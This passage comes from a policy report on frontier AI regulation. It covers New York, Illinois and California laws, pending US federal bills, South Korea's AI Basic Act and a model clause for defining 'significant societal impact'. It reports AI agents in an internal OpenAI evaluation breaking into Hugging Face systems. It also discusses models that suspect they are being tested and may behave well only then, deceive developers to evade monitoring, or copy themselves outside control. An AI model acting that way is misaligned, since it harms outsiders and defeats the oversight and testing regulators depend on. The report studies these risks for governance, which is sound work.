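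Some of the changes made the act stronger. The casualty threshold fell from 100 to just over 50. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the final text drops a requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

The final act still forbids some releases, but for a different reason. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but nothing about whether the model is safe. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty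 of $1,000 a day on top of what it owes. The new office that administers the act can require more information by regulation, so the filing could become more useful.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

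The auditor can see whatever the job reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. In return, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the company restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read these documents on its premises. The auditor's report must describe any serious departures from the act and assess whether the company has given named senior people real power to carry out its safety commitments. This helps with Bovens's problem of many hands, because an outsider checks whether the people said to be responsible for a release had the power to stop it.

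The audit has three weaknesses as a check on releases. The auditor, whom the company pays, examines whether the company complied with the act and its own framework, but cannot forbid a release. An annual audit may also come months after a model has gone on sale, when the company may already have replaced it. Finally, the company sends the state a redacted copy of the report, so the officials who enforce the act may know less than the auditor.

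### Orders, promises and bills in Washington

At the start of June 2026, the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which sets out a voluntary framework for developers. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law the next day (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

In September leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set. A company that misses the deadline breaks a promise to the president, but that is not in itself illegal.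 A company that falsely claimed to have met the deadline might breach SB 53, which forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

The administration may have more control than these voluntary texts suggest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Export controls are one legal tool for this, since they let the government require a licence before a company gives foreigners access to controlled technology. Officials can act quickly this way, but they seldom have to publish their reasons, and a company that depends on their goodwill has little incentive to complain.

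Congress has yet to turn any of the main proposals into law.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a model | Who would supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu's "kill switch" bill | Bill, announced in July | The Department of Homeland Security, in certain emergencies | – |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Negotiators had published no text by mid-September | The government, with a right to challenge it in federal court | In dispute |
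| FRONTIER Act | Bill, revised in November | The Commerce Department | Licensed independent verifiers |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | The Commerce Department, whose approval every covered release would need | Independent verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The Secretary of Commerce | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the first proposal, by the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu. The bill would let the government shut down a model, but this would help only if somebody detected the emergency in time and the company still controlled the model. The details of the Senate draft are less certain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on accounts from aides and others close to the talks. The draft would require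 developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, but the negotiators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with the support of Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Hashim and colleagues write that Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and no longer has Obernolte's formal backing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime.

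Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The discussion draft that followed goes further and would require models to meet government standards. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the draft could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would start almost immediately.

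### Harm before any release

All three state acts define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A company that uses a new model only internally has therefore not deployed it and doesn't have to publish a report on it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The attack harmed a company outside the test even though the public had no access to the agents.

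The state acts place some requirements on internal use. A large developer's framework must cover it, including the risk that a model will get around the company's controls. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the regulator has to agree to one. Both states keep the summaries confidential and exempt them from public records laws.

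The duty to report incidents has a larger gap. Under SB 53, a company must report a loss of control or a theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, if the incident causes death or bodily injury. It must also report catastrophic harm, as well as a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it. An AI system could break into another company's computers and do $50 million of damage without injuring anyone, and the incident could fall outside all four categories.

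New York's original act would have covered many such cases. It counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a safety incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Its definition of deployment included a developer's own use of a model, except for training and evaluation, so the ban on dangerous releases would not have applied to agents in a test.

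The July text of the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a better definition of an incident, which includes any loss of control and any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. Reports of harmless failures are valuable because they reveal weaknesses before they cause deaths, which is why airlines report near misses. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the November revision adds civil penalties for near misses.

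California's suit may make developers more careful about internal tests, and a claim over harm to an outsider need not depend on whether the developer had "deployed" anything. But the state sued four months after the attack. For a model that could do far more damage, somebody would have to check the company's containment before the test begins. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked senators to require examinations before both internal and external deployment. Of the proposals, the SAFE draft would do this most directly, by having government evaluators test models before either kind of use.

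### What a gatekeeper could know

An official who can block a model needs reliable evidence about how it will behave, but safety tests have become harder to interpret because models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

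Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no misbehaviour. If *n* of those tests are informative, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With all 1,000 tests, the limit is about 0.3%. In the worst case, the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so only the 4% of tests that raised no suspicion are informative. Then *n* is 40 and the limit rises to about 7%, which is almost no reassurance for a model that handles millions of tasks a day.

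The real situation is probably better than this worst case, because a model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would. It could also be worse, if the model suspects tests without showing it. A gatekeeper who cannot tell which is true should give less weight to a clean test result and ask for other evidence, such as records of the model's behavior in ordinary work inside the company. Releasing the model to a limited number of users would provide further evidence.

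Companies can also make public reports harder for outsiders to assess by removing evidence. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up.

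Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a report meant to reduce a risk should not help competitors increase it. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it. SB 53 permits similar redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The act should also let a state official read that text without first suing the company. Elected legislators could then ask the official, in closed session if necessary, whether the redactions hid anything that should have stopped the release.

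Even perfect evidence would leave a gatekeeper with a difficult decision. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an independent verifier asks whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. In money terms, the model passes if

*B* > *p* × *H*,

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do. Say the benefit is $20 billion and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the probability is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. If it is one in 100, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite answers.

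The test also allows any level of risk if the benefits are large enough, even though many of the people bearing the risk might benefit little. An elected body should set a maximum acceptable risk, and verifiers could then weigh benefits against risks that fall below that limit.

Emergency powers have a similar gap. Bureau of AI points out that neither "emergency" in California's latest recommendations nor "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE outline specifies what evidence would justify an order. Officials need some discretion because nobody can list every disaster in advance, but a statute could name a few events, such as a model copying itself outside the company's control, that require an official to decide within hours whether to issue an order.

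### Licences, audits and damages

Advocates of binding standards argue that companies have shown they cannot set their own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's letter asks Congress to let the government set enforceable safety standards and to make independent audits mandatory. The case for licensing is strongest when a mistake is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download.

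However, licensing gives officials great power. The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee who could delay a critic's model or rush a friend's through. A licensing law would therefore need safeguards that informal approval mostly lacks, such as published reasons and court review.

Audit and disclosure cost less and leave the decision with the company, which usually knows most about its model. They also help the government learn what to regulate. But an auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee may avoid awkward findings. The July FRONTIER Act deals with this well by giving verifiers a commercial reason to be strict. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

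The same bill lets officials raise the amount of computation or spending that brings a developer under the act, but not lower it. This is a flaw because better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and a future regulator might be unable to keep such models under the law. California's arrangement is safer because, from 2027, its technology department must advise every year on whether to change the definitions, in either direction.

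Liability rules don't require officials to predict which model will cause harm. The SAFE draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a victim of a runaway agent might have an easier case than under ordinary negligence law. But Shavell's argument about firms that cannot pay applies fully to catastrophes. A company worth $500 billion could compensate a hacked competitor but could not cover the damage from a $10 trillion disaster. Liability is therefore a poor substitute for checks on the gravest risks, though it is a good remedy for incidents like the one in July.

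Opponents of mandates reply that approval would delay useful models and favour companies large enough to afford the procedure, while foreign developers carried on without it. Delay is harmful if a model would speed up medical research, and an official who blocks a harmless model seldom gets the blame for cures that arrive late. The concern about small companies applies less to the July FRONTIER Act, which limits independent verification to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

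### Should federal law replace state law?

Another objection is that companies should not have to follow fifty different state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

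The objection is weaker than it sounds for frontier models, because the three states use nearly identical definitions. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. Each act also lets a developer satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following a federal regime that the state accepts as equivalent, though Illinois requires that regime to include independent audits.

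The differences could soon grow. On 18 November, California published recommendations that include safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and authority to order an immediate shutdown. Bureau of AI reports that the governor-elect intends to work on the recommendations with legislators starting in January. If California adopts them, developers will have a stronger case for a single national rule.

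Congress should still be careful about when it overrides state laws. The SAFE draft would cancel state rules on the day it passed but start its own main duties 18 months later, so developers could be subject to neither in the meantime. Keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin would avoid that gap.

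## How a law could define significant societal impact

The laws in this report use different thresholds for impact, including fifty casualties, 10²⁶ computing operations and a recruiter looking at a score. If a statute uses the term "significant societal impact" without defining it, a regulator or court will have to choose what to measure.

### Eight tests and three systems

Three invented systems show how much depends on that choice.

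- A welfare agency scores 40,000 benefit claims a year for fraud. The software wrongly flags 5% of the claimants, or 2,000 people, and a caseworker decides each flagged claim.
- A company releases a general-purpose model that 200 million people use. It trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue of $5 billion.
- A social media company with 50 million users and revenue of $2 billion changes its news feed so that posts that provoke replies appear higher. The change relies on a small model and makes no decision about any individual.

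| Test | A law that uses something similar | Fraud score | General-purpose model | News-feed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed fields of use | The EU's "high-risk" list | Covered if the list includes benefits | Not covered until someone adapts it to a listed use | Not covered |
| Influence on decisions about individuals | Colorado's "materially influence" | Covered | Not covered until someone uses it for such decisions | Not covered |
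| Scored questionnaire | Canada's impact scores | Covered, at a level that depends on the answers | Hard to score because its uses vary | Probably a low score |
| Number of people affected | The EU's rules for very large platforms | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Computing power or revenue | American frontier laws | Not covered | Covered | Covered only if revenue alone is enough |
| Size of possible harm | "Catastrophic risk" in American state laws | Not covered | Covered if a disaster is foreseeable | Not covered |
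| Effects on public debate or institutions | China's "social mobilisation capacity" | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Designation by a regulator | The EU's power to designate models with "systemic risk" | Covered if the regulator acts | Covered if the regulator acts | Covered if the regulator acts |

Designation is the only test that could cover all three systems, but a regulator can't designate a system until it finds out about it. By then the agency may have been scoring claims for years. A regulator can avoid this delay by designating classes of systems in advance, such as all software that scores benefit claims.

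If a law measures impact by the number of people affected, the result depends on whom it counts. The fraud software scores 40,000 people and wrongly flags 2,000. If caseworkers corrected three quarters of those mistakes, 500 people would wrongly lose a benefit. Legislators should count everyone the system scores, because the agency knows that number before launch, while the other two are predictions made by an agency that wants to use the system.

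Adding up financial losses hides how unevenly people bear them. If each of those 500 people lost $2,000, the total would be $1 million. A news feed that cost each of its 50 million users two cents would cause the same total loss, but few people would consider the two equally serious.

Effects on public debate are hard to predict. In 2010 Facebook showed about 61 million American users a message encouraging them to vote. Bond and colleagues estimated in *Nature* (2012) that it produced about 340,000 extra votes, or one for every 180 people. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 election. This changed what people saw but did not significantly change how polarised they were. An official reviewing either change beforehand could not have been confident of the result. The number of people a feed reaches is therefore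 a better legal threshold for significant impact than its predicted effect. The company can discuss the predicted effect in its impact assessment.

The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of the population. These platforms must assess risks to elections and civic debate every year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks, but they don't need permission to introduce the features.

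### South Korea's two-step test

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines a list of areas with a broad standard. It defines high-impact AI as systems with "the potential to significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights" in a listed area, as translated by the American research centre CSET in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The ten areas include drinking water, medical devices, school assessment, public bodies' decisions about public services, and judgements such as "employment and loan assessments". The government can add others by presidential decree.

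*AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), by the law firm BKL, summarizes the science ministry's guideline on the second step. A company should consider the nature of the rights at stake and how much the risk is heightened. It may also consider the system's benefits and social acceptability, which gives it considerable room to judge its own product favorably.

The company must classify its system before providing it and can ask the ministry to confirm the classification. If the system is high-impact, the company must manage its risks, plan how to explain its results and assign people to oversee it. The company only has to "endeavor" to assess the effects on fundamental rights in advance.

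Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, shows how the ministry then narrowed the act without amending it. The guideline largely excludes systems that leave the decision to a person. In hiring, it covers only full automation. The ministry also interprets the duties as binding companies that supply AI to others, and treats a business that uses the AI as a "user" whom the act protects. If an employer buys a hiring tool, the supplier owes duties to the employer, and the job applicant gets almost no protection. Park objects that AI affects people regardless of who signed the contract.

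The statute lists public bodies' decisions, but the guideline covers only certain fully automated ones, so the caseworker's involvement would probably take the fraud score outside the oversight rules. Nobody would then have to check whether the caseworker catches the score's mistakes. The European Commission's draft guidelines avoid this circularity because they don't exempt a system on the grounds that a human oversees it.

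Korean lawyers disagree about how far the exclusion goes. In the column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), Lee Keun-woo warns that a person's name on the approval form is unlikely to help a company whose staff simply copy the software's ranking. Lee also thinks the words "such as" could bring promotions and insurance underwriting under the act. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 김 (2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at BKL, finds it unclear whether the act covers insurance pricing, automated investing or personnel decisions other than hiring.

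Kang also points out that a bank could build its own model, use it to refuse loans, and argue that it provides loans rather than AI. A national business federation wants the law to distinguish more clearly between AI for internal use and services for customers, according to *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) in the newspaper Busan Ilbo. That distinction makes sense for software that summarises meetings, but not for a loan model, which affects customers even though they never use it.

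조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries about the act by September 2026, 117 of them about what counts as high-impact. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the newspaper that binding law, not a ministry notice, should define "significant impact". In *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), the American think tank ITIF had urged legislators to narrow the act's definitions and fix its "blunt regulatory triggers".

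The act has a separate test for the most powerful systems. A system meets it only if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses a risk of broad and significant effects on life, safety or rights. A developer whose system reaches the computing threshold can therefore still argue that the act's safety duties don't apply.

Companies must already comply, but the ministry is holding off on most investigations and fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. Members of parliament introduced nine amendment bills in about six weeks last summer. One would add decisions about assigning work and managing staff to the list, and another would let the state designate high-risk models (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the act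 and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 covers activities in the life of AI systems that have "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The treaty also requires governments to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. It could therefore cover the news-feed change, even though the company makes no decisions about individuals.

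The treaty also requires governments to adopt measures for managing AI risks, including testing before first use where appropriate. They must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban. But governments choose the measures, so an organisation would learn little from the treaty alone about whether it could launch a particular system.

Each government must apply the treaty to public authorities and companies acting for them, but has more freedom over other companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Norway will apply the treaty's principles to private companies, while Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply them mainly through its AI Act, though it says other EU laws may contribute. The AI Act does not list ordinary news feeds as high-risk.

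By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including Britain, the United States and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. The encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the treaty enters into force at least three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU is not a member state, so three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. Even if four countries met that requirement on 10 December, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

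### How vague can a law be?

American courts can strike down a law that fails to give people fair notice of what it forbids or that invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk. The court did not object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did.

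A threshold of "significant societal impact" could raise a similar difficulty for a general-purpose model, because officials would have to imagine its typical use before anyone had used it. The fraud score is easier to classify, since the agency knows whom it will score and why. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal law, so a fine for misclassifying a system would be much safer from a vagueness challenge than a prison sentence. The European Court of Human Rights accepts some vagueness if people can reasonably foresee a law's consequences, with legal advice if necessary.

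Legislators can ask a regulator to make a vague term precise, but they cannot hand over the whole decision. The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle", a lenient test that the Supreme Court applied again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous. If Congress wants a regulator to define "significant", the statute should therefore expressly give it that power. German legislators have less freedom to delegate where fundamental rights are at stake, as the ruling on police data analysis shows. Even lawful delegation can allow important decisions to be made without a parliamentary vote, as in Korea, where a ministry decided that job applicants would lose most of their protection.

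Numerical thresholds make it clear when a law applies, but they encourage organisations to stay just below them. Several French labour rules apply to firms with 50 or more employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that unusually many firms stop at 49. If an AI law applied from 10,000 claims a year, the welfare agency could divide its 40,000 claims among five regional copies of the software, each handling 8,000. Legislators can prevent this by requiring the agency to count claims across similar systems together. They can also phase in duties so that fewer take effect at any one threshold.

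A threshold based on computing power also becomes outdated. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations about 27 months later using 10²⁵.

### A broad standard or a precise rule?

The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the two in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A precise rule costs more to write, because legislators must settle its content in advance, but it is cheaper to apply. On cost alone, a rule is better if

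*N* × *s* > *F*,

where *N* is the number of systems to classify, *s* is the saving on each classification, and *F* is the extra cost of writing the rule. If the rule costs $5 million more to write and saves $20,000 in legal advice per system, it pays for itself after 250 systems. This favours precise rules for the thousands of hiring tools and broad standards for a few dozen frontier models. Legislators have often done the opposite, partly because computing power is easier to measure than influence on a recruiter.

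The case for a broad standard is that lawmakers can't list uses that don't exist yet. Companies can also redesign a product to avoid a precise definition, while a court applying a standard can look at what the product does. Korea's bill on assigning work shows how a list becomes outdated, since employers were already using AI for more than hiring.

However, much of a standard's meaning becomes clear only when a judge applies it. That works for compensation after an injury, but an organisation that must meet a requirement before deployment needs to know beforehand whether it applies. A precise rule, combined with a power to designate new classes of system in advance, is better for such requirements. Korea's confirmation procedure would also help if officials had to answer quickly, but Lee warns companies to allow considerable time for a reply.

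### A model clause

The clause below is written for an ordinary statute. It covers only the decision to deploy a system, so people would need a separate right to meaningful human review of decisions about them. Italics mark choices on which reasonable drafters disagree.

1. This section binds any organisation, *public or private*, that deploys a covered AI system. Providers must give deployers the information they need to comply.
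2. An organisation deploys a system when it first releases it, *uses it in its own work*, or tests it where it could foreseeably harm outsiders. A change that could substantially alter the system's effects is a new deployment.
3. A system is covered if the organisation should expect that, within a year, it will (a) have more than a trivial influence on consequential decisions about *5,000* people, or (b) select, rank or generate information for *10 million* people a month. A system is also covered if (c) it belongs to a class that *the regulator* has designated, with published reasons, because a failure could kill people or disrupt public institutions. Organisations must count similar systems together. Human involvement does not exempt a system.
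4. Before deployment, the organisation must show by realistic tests that named people can detect the system's serious errors, correct them, and stop the system in time to prevent serious harm.
5. The *head of the organisation* must sign a statement of the system's purpose, the alternatives considered, its legal basis, the test results and the remaining risks. In a government department, the minister must also sign.
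6. The organisation must publish the statement *30 days* before deployment. It may withhold trade secrets and details that would help criminals, but must show them to the reviewer and the courts.
7. An independent reviewer, whom the regulator chooses and the organisation pays, must publish an opinion within those 30 days. *The regulator may forbid deployment* during that time, with reasons that a court can review, but not because of lawful opinions the system might spread.
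8. Anyone whom the system affects, *or an association representing them*, may ask a court to suspend a system that breaches this section, without proving that the system made an error.
9. A company that breaches this section faces a fine of up to *4%* of worldwide annual revenue. A public body must reconsider, without the system, any adverse decision that relied on it. Knowingly signing a false statement is an offence.
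10. A reversible trial on at most *500* people for up to *six months* needs only a signed and published statement. An organisation has 60 days to comply if it must deploy in an emergency, or if its system unexpectedly passes a number in this section. For national security systems, *a parliamentary committee* receives the statement instead of the public.
11. Parliament must vote on the numbers in this section every *three* years. The old numbers apply until it does.

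### Reasons for the choices

The clause binds the organisation that decides to deploy an AI system, because that organisation chooses the system's purpose and can stop it. A drafter who relies mainly on arguments about official power might bind only public bodies. The case for including companies rests on the arguments about harm and domination, which also apply to a bank that refuses loans.

A broad definition of deployment covers the Korean bank's in-house model and the OpenAI test that harmed Hugging Face. Developers can fairly object that a 30-day wait would slow research, so the clause covers tests only where harm to outsiders is foreseeable, although a developer may misjudge whether it is. A social media company may test thousands of small ranking changes a year, so the clause applies only to changes that could substantially alter the feed's effects.

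The fraud score meets the decisions threshold, and the model and the news feed meet the reach threshold. The power to designate is for systems that meet neither, such as a dangerous model with few users or software that controls a power station. Where to set the thresholds is a matter of judgement. A threshold of 500 decisions would protect more people in small towns, while 50,000 would exclude the fraud score. Some drafters would let only parliament add a class of systems, which is more democratic but slower.

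The experiments on overseers justify requiring realistic tests. The welfare agency could test its overseers with planted errors. Nobody can read the conversations of 200 million users, so the model's developer would have to show that its staff can detect a dangerous pattern and withdraw the model quickly.

Requiring a signature addresses the problem of many hands by making one person answerable. A senior manager may understand the system better than the chief executive, but has less power to refuse a profitable launch. In government, parliament can question the minister who signed. The statement includes the legal basis because of Robodebt.

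Requiring publication thirty days before release gives outsiders time to object before people are exposed to the risk. Drafters worried about delay might choose ten days, or require publication only on the day of release, as California does. If the regulator chooses the reviewer, the organisation cannot hire a lenient one. The regulator needs enough staff to do this, and a country with few experts might start with public bodies.

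The power to forbid is the most contentious part of the clause. A department could otherwise publish a damning review and launch anyway, but a government could also use the power to delay products it dislikes, as China's filing regime shows. The exception for lawful opinions reduces that danger but may not satisfy American courts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in a feed as expression, though it left open the case of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. An American drafter might therefore drop the power to forbid for news feeds, and perhaps some of the publication duties.

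People seldom have the evidence to prove an error, so they can sue without proving one. Associations could also sue, as they did over SyRI. Businesses will fear lawsuits from competitors and campaigners. A court could discourage weak cases by ordering losers to pay costs, though this would also deter some good ones.

The clause requires public bodies to reconsider their decisions rather than pay fines, because fining a welfare agency mostly moves taxpayers' money within government. Officials have a strong reason to comply, since redoing thousands of cases is expensive and embarrassing. The criminal offence covers only deliberate falsehoods, so it doesn't punish people for misreading a vague threshold.

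The limits on trials prevent pilots from running indefinitely. The emergency rule exists so that a hospital does not have to wait a month for software it needs during an epidemic. Deciding who should review secret systems is harder. A judge might be more independent than a parliamentary committee, but the committee can question ministers about why they want the system.

The vote every three years makes legislators consider new evidence and take responsibility for the numbers. Some drafters would let the regulator adjust them annually, because AI changes much faster than legislation does. The old numbers stay in force if no vote takes place, because opponents could otherwise end the requirement by preventing one.
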